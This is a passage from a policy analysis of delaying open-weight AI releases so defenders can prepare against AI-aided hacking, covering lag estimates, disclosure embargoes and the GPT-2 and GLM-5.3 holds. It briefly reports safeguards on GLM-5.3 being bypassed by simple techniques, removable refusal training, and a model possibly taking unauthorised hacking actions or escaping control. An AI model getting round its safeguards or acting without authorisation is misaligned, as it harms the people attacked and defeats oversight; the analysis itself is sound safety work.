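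The simple model's results also depend on its assumptions, especially that half the work prevents half the harm. If operators fix their most exposed systems first, the early months of work will prevent more than their share of the harm, and waiting for the last few months will achieve less. But some defences do nothing until they are complete. With those, a 12-month programme leaves 700 units of harm after a release in month 5 and 400 after a release in month 8, so the three-month delay prevents 300 units. If some attackers already have a substitute, their share of the harm happens despite the delay.

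### What if new capabilities arrive before the defences are finished?

The analysis so far covers only one capability, but developers keep producing new ones. A Lawfare article predicted that training models for biological research would give them dangerous biological skills, much as training for software engineering had made Mythos good at hacking. Defenders might then have to start preparing for biological threats while they are still repairing software.

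Suppose people foresee a new capability every six months, and developers publish each one eight months later. Each needs 12 months of defence work, and the same defenders handle them one at a time, in order. The first does 67 units of harm, as before. The second is published only two months after defenders start on it, and does about 417 units. The third is published four months before they start on it, and does 1,000. The fourth does 1,600, and each later one does 600 more than the one before.

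A constant delay can't clear this backlog. To keep the harm from each capability at 67 units, developers would have to hold back the first for 8 months, the second for 14, the third for 20 and the fourth for 26. Delays would soon last for years, and Toner's temporary restriction would become the kind of indefinite restriction she argues against.

Defenders can avoid the backlog if they work faster than new capabilities arrive. In this example, a second group working in parallel would be enough, unless both groups need the same few engineers. Defenders could also choose defences that work against several threats at once. A power company that learns to install software fixes within days is better prepared for any model that finds software flaws, including models that don't exist yet. A vaccine that works against many viruses would have a similar advantage.

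Tim Willis (2020), of Google's security research team Project Zero, wrote that if patches (software repairs) take too long, new flaws appear faster than software makers can fix them, and catching up then takes an enormous effort. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* applies the same reasoning to open releases. Whether open-weight models reduce risk overall depends on whether defences spread faster than the models improve and attackers get hold of them.

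### The embargo on software flaws

Security researchers have long used temporary delays. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program reports it privately to the program's maker and keeps the details secret while the maker prepares a patch. Publishing the flaw immediately would inform users and attackers at the same time.

Researchers at Project Zero (2019) had used a version of this for over a decade in which the maker decided how long to wait. Many patches took more than six months and some never came, so the team adopted a deadline. Under its *90+30 policy*, the maker has 90 days to issue a patch. If it does, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install the patch, then publishes the details. If the maker misses the deadline, the team publishes anyway, though it may allow 14 more days when a patch is nearly ready.

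By July 2025, makers had fixed 96.9% of the 1,927 flaws that Project Zero had reported since it introduced this grace period in 2015. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page shows that the team was still using the 90-day deadline in November 2026. The team acknowledges that some makers may have put its reports ahead of ones without a deadline, so the 96.9% figure probably overstates the benefit to users overall. But independent research also suggests that disclosure speeds up repair. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely at any given moment.

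So the length of an embargo affects how quickly people work, as well as how much time they have. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models this effect to find the best time to disclose a flaw. The simple model above omits it by assuming that defenders work at the same pace whatever the release date. If a fixed date makes them hurry, announcing one could be better than promising to wait until everyone is ready.

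Project Zero shortens the maker's deadline for fixing a flaw from 90 days to 7 when it finds that someone is already using the flaw in attacks. Even without evidence of an attack, it wants quick repairs because attackers often discover the same flaws independently. The counterpart for AI models is a rival developer that publishes an equivalent model.

Project Zero has made exceptions for unusually difficult repairs. It waited 216 days to publish Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in computer processors. In July 2025 it also began a trial of announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected (Willis, 2025). It gives no technical details, but companies that depend on the product can prepare for a patch. A developer could similarly announce what an unreleased model can do while keeping its weights private.

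An embargo may work less well for AI models than for software flaws. A flawed program usually has one maker, who can repair it, and everyone can tell when the patch exists. A model that is good at hacking may threaten thousands of organisations, and no single patch would protect them all. A deadline puts pressure on a software company that cares about its reputation, but it may do little for a small water utility with no security staff.

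Missing the deadline is also more serious for an open model release than for a software flaw. Project Zero says that publishing a few unfixed flaws barely helps attackers, because each report typically covers only one part of a working attack and a patch usually follows soon. A model that can build whole attacks by itself leaves attackers with much less to do, and its developer can't withdraw the weights if the defences are late.

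Early access for defenders also has problems. Project Zero generally refuses to share its reports with affected third parties during an embargo. It has seen such arrangements lead to a greater risk of leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. An AI developer can reduce the risk of leaks by offering access through an interface instead of handing over the weights, but it still has to decide who should have access.

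Commey recommends tying a defender-first release to milestones, such as tested patches and support for organisations that couldn't protect themselves without help. This would stop a developer from counting a delay as a success just because time had passed. But without a date, the work could drift, as Project Zero saw when software makers set their own schedules. A planned date with a short extension for work that is nearly finished would keep some of the pressure to finish. Developers of very dangerous models might reasonably allow an extension longer than 14 days, since they can't undo a release.

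### Where the argument stops working

Toner doubts that her strategy would work if progress were very fast or several threats arose at once, especially during economic disruption and international conflict. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* warns that safety measures and laws could fall further behind if AI systems take over much of the work of improving AI.

The strategy could fail because of just one threat. Toner accepts that changing how infrastructure operators handle security may be extremely difficult, in which case AI-aided attacks could do enormous damage before the changes are made.

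She also worries that someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes existing open-weight models much better at hacking. Nobody could delay this capability by withholding weights, because people would already have them. In the simple model, the discovery would be like a release on the day people first learn of the danger, which comes to 600 units with a 12-month programme. Developers therefore have a reason to consider what a model might be able to do after other people improve it, as well as what it can do when they test it.

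Toner applies her argument only to people misusing AI, not to humans losing control of AI systems. Societies have often adapted to technologies that gave powerful tools to people who would misuse them, but they have no experience with machines more capable than people, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work in that case. Delaying an open release would also do little about a model that escapes control inside the company that built it, since that could happen before anyone publishes the weights.

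## How many months do open-weight models trail closed ones?

Recent estimates put the best open-weight models two to eight months behind the best closed ones. For hacking, most estimates published in 2026 fall between four and seven months. Defenders get roughly this much time even if every open-weight developer publishes as soon as it can, and any deliberate delay adds to it.

### How to measure a lag

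Researchers can measure the lag as the time between a closed model first reaching a certain score on a test and an open-weight model matching it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) uses an index from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis that scores models from 2024 to 2026 on a common scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka counts back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well.

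Moonshot AI, for example, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so an average over several months will be longer than the lag on release days. For a fixed capability, the release-day lag is more useful because attackers can download the model from that day.

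When closed models improve in jumps, the measured lag depends heavily on which comparison is used. Suppose the best closed model scores 40 in January and a new one scores 70 in May. In June, an open-weight model scores 45. Under Raschka's rule the lag is one month, because the May model was the first closed model to score at least 45. Comparing the open model with the closed model that has the closest score, the January one, gives five months. A straight line between the two closed scores passes 45 in late January, which gives a lag of a little over four months.

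Defenders cannot determine from any of these figures when an open-weight model will score 70. If they are preparing for what the May model can do, they need to know how long open-weight models will take to match it, and nobody can measure that until it happens.

### Estimates of general ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was about 7 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) updated the estimate in May using models released since January, and found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points.

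The lag in months is roughly the gap in points divided by the points closed models gain each month. Epoch's averages imply a gain of about 2.3 points a month in the first estimate and 2 in the second. If closed models started gaining 4 points a month, an 8-point gap would mean a lag of only two months, though open-weight models would be no closer in ability. The lag in months matters more to defenders because it determines when today's best abilities become downloadable.

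The change from three months to four may not mean much, because the scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That interval includes the scores of GPT-5 (150.0), released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 (158.2), released three days after Kimi K2.6. This score alone is consistent with a lag of eight months or no lag. An average over several models is more reliable, but a one-month difference between two averages is still weak evidence of a trend.

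Raschka's figures don't show a clear trend either. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. In 2026, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 175. Ergo was the best American open-weight model when Amazon published it on 1 December, but it only matched a closed model from June. On this index, the leading American open-weight model was about three months behind the leading Chinese one, so Chinese companies currently determine when a new level of ability can be downloaded.

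The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, has found longer lags. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put the model about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, had overall abilities similar to GPT-5.2's, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

The lag also varies between skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses 60 photographs of IKEA furniture being assembled. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months. A general index can hide differences between skills, so anyone worried about a particular danger needs a test of the skills involved.

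### Estimates of hacking ability

AISI's July 2026 study covers hacking in the most detail, using two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 tasks, each covering a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. AISI graded them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, while eight required at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at every task.

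At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The second kind of test was a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI's main range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for it. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in hacking ability even at its release.

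Together, the two tests give AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months. AISI gives less weight to the 7-month figure because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

CAISI reached a similar result for GLM-5.2 with different tests. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models that took different tests. On CAISI's scale, a model 400 points ahead has ten times the odds of solving a task, so if the weaker model solves a task half the time, the stronger one should solve it about 91% of the time. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 on par with Opus 4.6 at hacking, which means a lag of four months, compared with six months for its overall ability.

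The two agencies then tested Kimi K3 together in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how far the models' abilities differed at a single date, but it doesn't give a lag in months. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models finished it in six and seven.

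Kimi K3 was further behind on ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on 41 real flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. A model receives a flaw and must build the most powerful exploit it can. The most serious outcome lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best closed models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 never did. The agencies based their overall score for Kimi K3 on this one benchmark, so that score is less certain than their scores for other models.

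In October 2026, Barry reported in Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking ability, scored at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The index combines results from about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one score, and most of these benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits. Epoch had created it for an earlier article on Claude Mythos Preview.

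AISI tested the gap again in December, using three new ranges with stronger security measures. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI reports that the open-weight model matched a closed model that represented the frontier in June. The weights came out in November, so the lag was about five months. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed broadly the same since July, though the models anyone could download had become much more capable.

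| Estimate | What the tests covered | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | Average of leading models | 3 months |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General ability | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
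| AISI, July 2026 | 70 narrow hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Index of hacking benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release |
| AISI, December 2026 | Attacks on three new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

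There is much less evidence of this kind for biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI that put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both hacking and biology tasks. AISI warns that its own results are not evidence about abilities other than hacking. Someone deciding how long to withhold a model with dangerous biological skills would therefore have little evidence to guide them.

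### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes from testing different skills. An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit that uses it, and open-weight models have caught up faster at the first task than at the second. In June, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that GLM-5.2 was in roughly the same range as that model at finding flaws in targeted tests. But when CAISI ran ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview 57.2%.

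GLM-5.3 shows the same pattern at a higher level. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known flaws. Anthropic's newer closed model, Mythos 5, scored 83.8%. Judged by CyberGym alone, GLM-5.3 no longer lags, but on ExploitBench it scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

Open-weight models tend to trail by longer on longer tasks, because small differences in reliability at each step can compound. If a model can't recover from mistakes, it will complete a 32-step attack less than 20% of the time when it succeeds at 95% of individual steps, but more than 70% of the time when it succeeds at 99%. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*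 (2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

The measured gap also depends on whether the benchmark is public. Developers can train on tasks similar to those in a public benchmark, and sometimes the questions themselves end up in the training data (contamination). CAISI therefore wrote a private test, PortBench, in which models rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on it, compared with 60.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. On a public exam in PhD-level science, GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8, 91.4% to 90.9%.

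Contamination may not explain all of this difference. Most leading models score above 90% on the science exam, so it can no longer separate them well, while PortBench leaves plenty of room for stronger models to score higher. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on its private test, CAISI found the model significantly below even the older Opus 4.6.

Weak elicitation makes the lag look longer than it is. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example by improving its instructions or giving it better tools. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics benchmarks were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. AISI says its results probably underestimate open-weight models slightly because it didn't optimise its setup for them. Evaluators usually have a few weeks with a model, while people who download the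 weights can keep improving how they use it for years.

The measured lag also depends on how closed models are tested. CAISI switched off some of the safeguards on American models, such as filters that block dangerous requests, to measure their full hacking ability. Ordinary customers can't do this, but the comparison is still the right one for defenders who want advance warning, because people who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

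Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic, for instance, must have had Mythos Preview for some time before announcing it. If researchers could count from the day a company first had a capability, every lag would be longer. But the extra time helps outside defenders only if the company warns them.

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may shorten the lag. A developer that can query a closed model can copy some of its abilities without having to discover how to produce them. A distilled model may also do better on familiar kinds of questions than on new ones, which would help explain why open-weight models do worse on private tests. Nobody has established how many months distillation takes off the lag.

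Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, yet GLM-5.3 came close to it within months. If distillation were the main way to catch up, restricting access should have lengthened the lag, since other developers would have had few of the model's outputs to train on. Z.ai could have learned from other closed models that were on sale, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company also trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. A developer that can train a model this way depends less on having a stronger model to copy.

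### How well did people predict the lag?

*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) dates the announcement of Mythos Preview to 7 April 2026. That month, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, expected open-weight models to catch up in about six months. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reportedly expected them to take 12 to 18 months.

Uncertainty was reasonable because Mythos Preview was a much bigger step than usual. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 almost never succeeded at developing exploits by itself. In one experiment with flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. When AISI published its estimate of 4 to 7 months in July, it warned that the estimate didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. The open-weight models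 it had tested had only caught up with closed models from before that jump.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks, so they were due a little under five months after Mythos Preview was announced. Fasano and colleagues reported in September that, in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. If both models had the same number of attempts, their success rates were about 12% and 14%, a difference that would often arise by chance between two equally good models. In its own assessment, published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

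Stamos was therefore nearly right, and if anything slightly too cautious. Clark's estimate was much too long for this skill, and it also looks too long for complete attacks on networks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, seven months after Mythos Preview was announced, matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges. Mythos 5 is better than Mythos Preview at building exploits and is unlikely to be much worse at using them in a longer attack. Even the shortest time Clark gave would have run until April 2027.

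### Was GLM-5.3 five months behind or seven?

Epoch's estimate that GLM-5.3 trails closed models by six to seven months may be longer than the gap of about five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 only because it includes the weeks after GLM-5.3's release. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, wrote on 23 October that the best open-weight model scored about the same as the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". That places the closed models between late March and late April, a period that includes the announcement of Mythos Preview. If so, Epoch and Anthropic agree about how capable GLM-5.3 is.

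Alternatively, the six to seven months may be counted back from the release of the weights. The comparison would then be with February, when the best closed models were Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and Epoch's index would place GLM-5.3 clearly below Mythos Preview. This could also be true, because the index combines many benchmarks, and a model that is almost as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits can still have a lower average if it does worse at other hacking tasks.

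But GLM-5.3's ability to build exploits is hard to place as far back as February. Opus 4.6 almost never succeeded by itself, while GLM-5.3 succeeded about one time in eight. The ExploitBench results also favour the shorter lag. Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, which is close to the 57.2% CAISI measured for Mythos Preview and well above the 40.7% it measured for GPT-5.5. Z.ai and CAISI may have run the benchmark differently, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but the difference would have to be very large to put GLM-5.3 back at the level of Opus 4.6.

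The lag defenders should plan for depends on the attacker they are worried about. A skilled criminal group can do the parts of an attack that a model can't, so it benefits as soon as an open-weight model is good at one difficult step, such as building the exploit. For that group, five months is the safer assumption, though the lag may be only two months for finding flaws. An unskilled attacker needs a model that can carry out the whole attack, and open-weight models have generally taken longer to catch up on that. In 2026, they took five to seven months to do so on simulated networks, none of which had active human defenders.

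## How much time does a deliberate delay add?

A developer that holds back a model's weights adds as much time as it waits, unless a rival publishes an equally capable model first. OpenAI added about six months with its language model GPT-2 in 2019, and Z.ai added two weeks with GLM-5.3 in 2026.

Most of defenders' time to adapt comes from the existing lag between closed and open models. A deliberate delay begins only when a developer has weights it could publish. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and 129 days later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which builds exploits nearly as well. Z.ai then waited 14 days before publishing the weights, so the deliberate delay accounted for 14 of the 143 days defenders had.

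### How a rival can cut a delay short

Suppose a developer could publish a model today but waits *d* months, and a rival will publish an equally capable open-weight model in *r* months. Attackers can download a model with that capability as soon as either one is published, so the delay adds the smaller of *d* and *r* months.

If the rival's model is due in two months, a one-month delay adds one month of adaptation time. A six-month delay adds only two, because attackers can use the rival's model after that. For the other four months, the delay keeps the developer's model from people who wanted it without making anyone safer.

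Developers rarely know when a rival will publish. If the rival has the same chance of publishing on any given day and takes *m* months on average, a delay of *d* months adds an expected *m* × (1 − e^(−*d*/*m*)) months. With an average of two months, a one-month delay adds about 0.8 months and a six-month delay about 1.9. Extending the six months to a year would add only about three more days. The chance that the rival still hasn't published when the delay ends is 61% for a one-month delay and 5% for a six-month delay.

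A delay can add more time for one skill than for another, because a rival's model may match the delayed model at only some skills. In Z.ai's tests, the open-weight model Kimi K3 came within five points of GLM-5.3 at finding flaws. Kimi K3 was much worse at building exploits, scoring 32% on ExploitBench when tested by NIST, the US standards agency. That was more than 20 points below the score Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3. Holding back GLM-5.3 therefore withheld more capability from an attacker who needed a working exploit than from one who only needed to find a flaw.

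The developer's actions may also affect the rival's date. A company that announces a new ability shows others that it is achievable and may reveal something about how to achieve it. Refusing to publish a model can also give people a reason to build a replacement, as it did with GPT-2.

### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. Given a short prompt, the model could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. OpenAI had trained it in four sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only the smallest, with 124 million. It also withheld the training data and code. It was concerned that people would use the larger versions to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts.

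OpenAI made an early version of the adaptation argument. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, but expected that withholding the larger versions would limit how many did so at first and give the AI community more time to discuss the implications. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months, and published the four versions over nearly nine months.

| Date in 2019 | Version published | What OpenAI published with it |
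|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples written by all four versions |
| 20 August | 774 million | A six-month report and a model legal agreement for sharing unreleased models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A final report and a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

Publishing in stages let OpenAI compare the versions of GPT-2 before it released the largest. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of news articles that GPT-2 had written. The 355-million-parameter version averaged 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72, and the largest 6.91. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the largest version.

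Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremist groups could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for their own ideologies. But when OpenAI monitored online forums for signs of misuse, it found people discussing misuse and no strong evidence that anyone had gone further. Those people seemed to know little about machine learning.

The most concrete preparation was for detection. The samples OpenAI published in May included text from the versions it was still withholding, so outside researchers could build detectors before anyone could download those versions. By November, OpenAI's detector was about 95% accurate on text from the largest version, which OpenAI didn't consider good enough to rely on alone. If one message in a hundred came from GPT-2, a detector that misclassified about 5% of human messages and 5% of GPT-2 messages would flag roughly five human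 messages for each GPT-2 message it caught.

Other people replicated GPT-2 before OpenAI had finished releasing it. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced a 1.5-billion-parameter copy and a plan to publish it. After talking to OpenAI and others, Leahy decided against it, partly to avoid setting a precedent that would make it harder for developers to wait. The copy also turned out to be weaker than the original. On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, computer scientists from Brown University, published a copy called OpenGPT-2. It cost about $50,000 in cloud computing and did about as well as the original on most of their tests. They wanted to show that people without a large laboratory's resources could replicate the model. By then, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

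OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 for 264 days, but a replication, OpenGPT-2, appeared after 189, so the delay added a little over six months and the last 75 days added very little. This is good evidence that one developer could gain half a year in 2019, when few groups trained models of that size, but weak evidence that the time prevented harm, because nobody found much misuse after the release either.

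### Z.ai's two-week hold on GLM-5.3

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would publish the weights in two weeks, after safety tests and security hardening. Z.ai was concerned because, according to the model card, *GLM-5.3*, "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up the later stages of training.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws and expected some improvement, but the model's ability to build exploits grew well beyond what Z.ai had planned. The gains came from further training on the same base model as GLM-5.2. Since GLM-5.2's weights were already public, another developer could in principle have tried something similar, and Z.ai couldn't know how long it would stay ahead.

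According to eWeek, Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing-based consultancy Concordia AI, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety to justify delaying an open release.

The hold applied only to the weights. Customers could already use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's API or a coding subscription that started at $18 a month. Z.ai limited the model's sensitive exploit features to vetted security partners, who tested the model in controlled settings. So the two-week hold mainly delayed unsupervised use.

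Z.ai had also worked with outside specialists to look for flaws in real software. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and six security groups, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. They reported 2,436 confirmed vulnerabilities in 269 projects, including some in Android, Windows, macOS and the Linux kernel. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) lists 1,097 of the vulnerabilities as medium to high severity. Axios describes more than 1,000 as high or critical, which would be considerably more serious.

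Z.ai recorded the flaws in a public ledger but kept most of the details secret. According to a summary on news.baeke.info (2026), 53 flaws had been disclosed and 2,383 (about 98%) were under embargo at the time of the announcement, when the two weeks began. Google's Project Zero normally allows 90 days for a patch, more than six times as long. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their volunteer maintainers, and these scans could continue after the release.

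Z.ai has published little about the hardening. At the announcement, it said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Only the refusal training comes with a downloaded copy, and users can remove it. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past the released model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests.

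The model card doesn't describe any safety changes made during the hold. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on a German technology site, concludes that outsiders can't judge what Z.ai achieved in the two weeks. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

Z.ai published the full weights on 28 August, exactly two weeks after the announcement, although KIberblick also writes that an announced date had passed. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), Z.ai described the two weeks as extra time for a comprehensive safety evaluation. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported on 27 August that the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, were already available. Flash has 320 billion parameters, and the full model has 753 billion.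 Even if Flash could hack as well as the full model, its earlier release would have shortened the delay by only a day.

The licence did little to slow anyone down after publication, because only companies that sell access to models and have more than $10 billion in annual revenue need a security review by Z.ai. Hardware was a bigger obstacle. Even the most heavily compressed version takes up 217 gigabytes, and KIberblick calculates that a moderately compressed one would just fit on a desktop computer costing a little over €10,000. An established criminal group could afford that, though most hobbyists could not.

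No other developer seems to have published a model as good at building exploits during the hold. CAISI still ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model three weeks after its release. The full 14 days therefore count as added time. They add roughly 7 to 12% to the existing lag, which AISI measured at 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2.

Z.ai could have waited longer, but a competitor's release would have limited the benefit. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 82 days after Z.ai's announcement, and that model was probably at least as good at hacking as Z.ai's. A six-month delay would therefore have added less than three months of adaptation time, assuming that Moonshot kept to the same date.

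### Why postponing a closed model is different

OpenAI and Anthropic also postponed models in late 2026, but those models were closed. The Associated Press reported OpenAI's delay on 29 September in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Two months later, Anthropic postponed its newest model by six weeks (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

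Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that without stronger safeguards the model was more likely to help criminals or to take unauthorised actions itself, such as hacking. Anthropic therefore also limited employees' use of the model. Amodei said the company might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. He also described an earlier pause to improve Anthropic's misuse classifiers, programs that check whether a request is dangerous.

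If a company delays a closed model for six weeks to work on a classifier, that work remains useful after release, so the delay can reduce harm even if nobody outside the company uses the time. An open-weight developer could build the same classifier, but people who download the model can run it without one. The benefit of delaying open weights therefore depends much more on what outside defenders do with the time.

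Postponing a closed model can even leave those defenders with less time. Suppose a company plans to release a closed model in January, and a rival that doesn't rely on copying it will publish comparable weights in June. Defenders would have five months with the closed model before attackers could download an equivalent. If the company postpones by six weeks and the rival still publishes in June, defenders would have only three and a half months. The company can avoid this loss by giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or at least by telling them what the model can do.

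### How developers could delay for longer together

One company's delay adds more time if its rivals wait too. Suppose Alpha could publish a dangerous model now, Beta could publish an equivalent in two months, and Gamma in five. Each company that joins the delay waits six months after its model is ready.

| Companies that wait | First open release | Time added |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | Beta's, in month 2 | 2 months |
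| Alpha and Beta | Gamma's, in month 5 | 5 months |
| Alpha, Beta and Gamma | Alpha's, in month 6 | 6 months |
| Beta and Gamma | Alpha's, immediately | None |

An agreement has to include the developer that is about to publish, but not every developer in the world. A two-week delay may need only one participant, while a six-month delay needs the cooperation of everyone who could catch up in that time.

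#### Voluntary agreement

Something like this happened informally in 2019. Hugging Face, which hosts and develops open models, adopted a staged approach similar to OpenAI's, as did a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. Leahy's decision not to publish also helped, though his copy was weaker and publishing it might not have shortened OpenAI's delay by much.

Model developers have more to lose from waiting now that they compete for paying customers. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, for example, Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea said the company was on a "completely unsustainable commercial footing." A company in that position may find it hard to give up several months of attention from software developers.

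Amodei hopes that companies which accept costly delays will pressure others to do the same. But he has suggested that Anthropic wouldn't stand by while competitors passed it, so such restraint might end quickly.

A conditional promise would be easier to keep. Each developer could agree to withhold dangerous weights for a fixed time unless someone else released an equivalent model first. This exception would reduce protection very little, because waiting longer adds little once attackers have a substitute. A neutral tester would have to decide what counts as equivalent, since developers would be tempted to count weaker models.

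#### Government review

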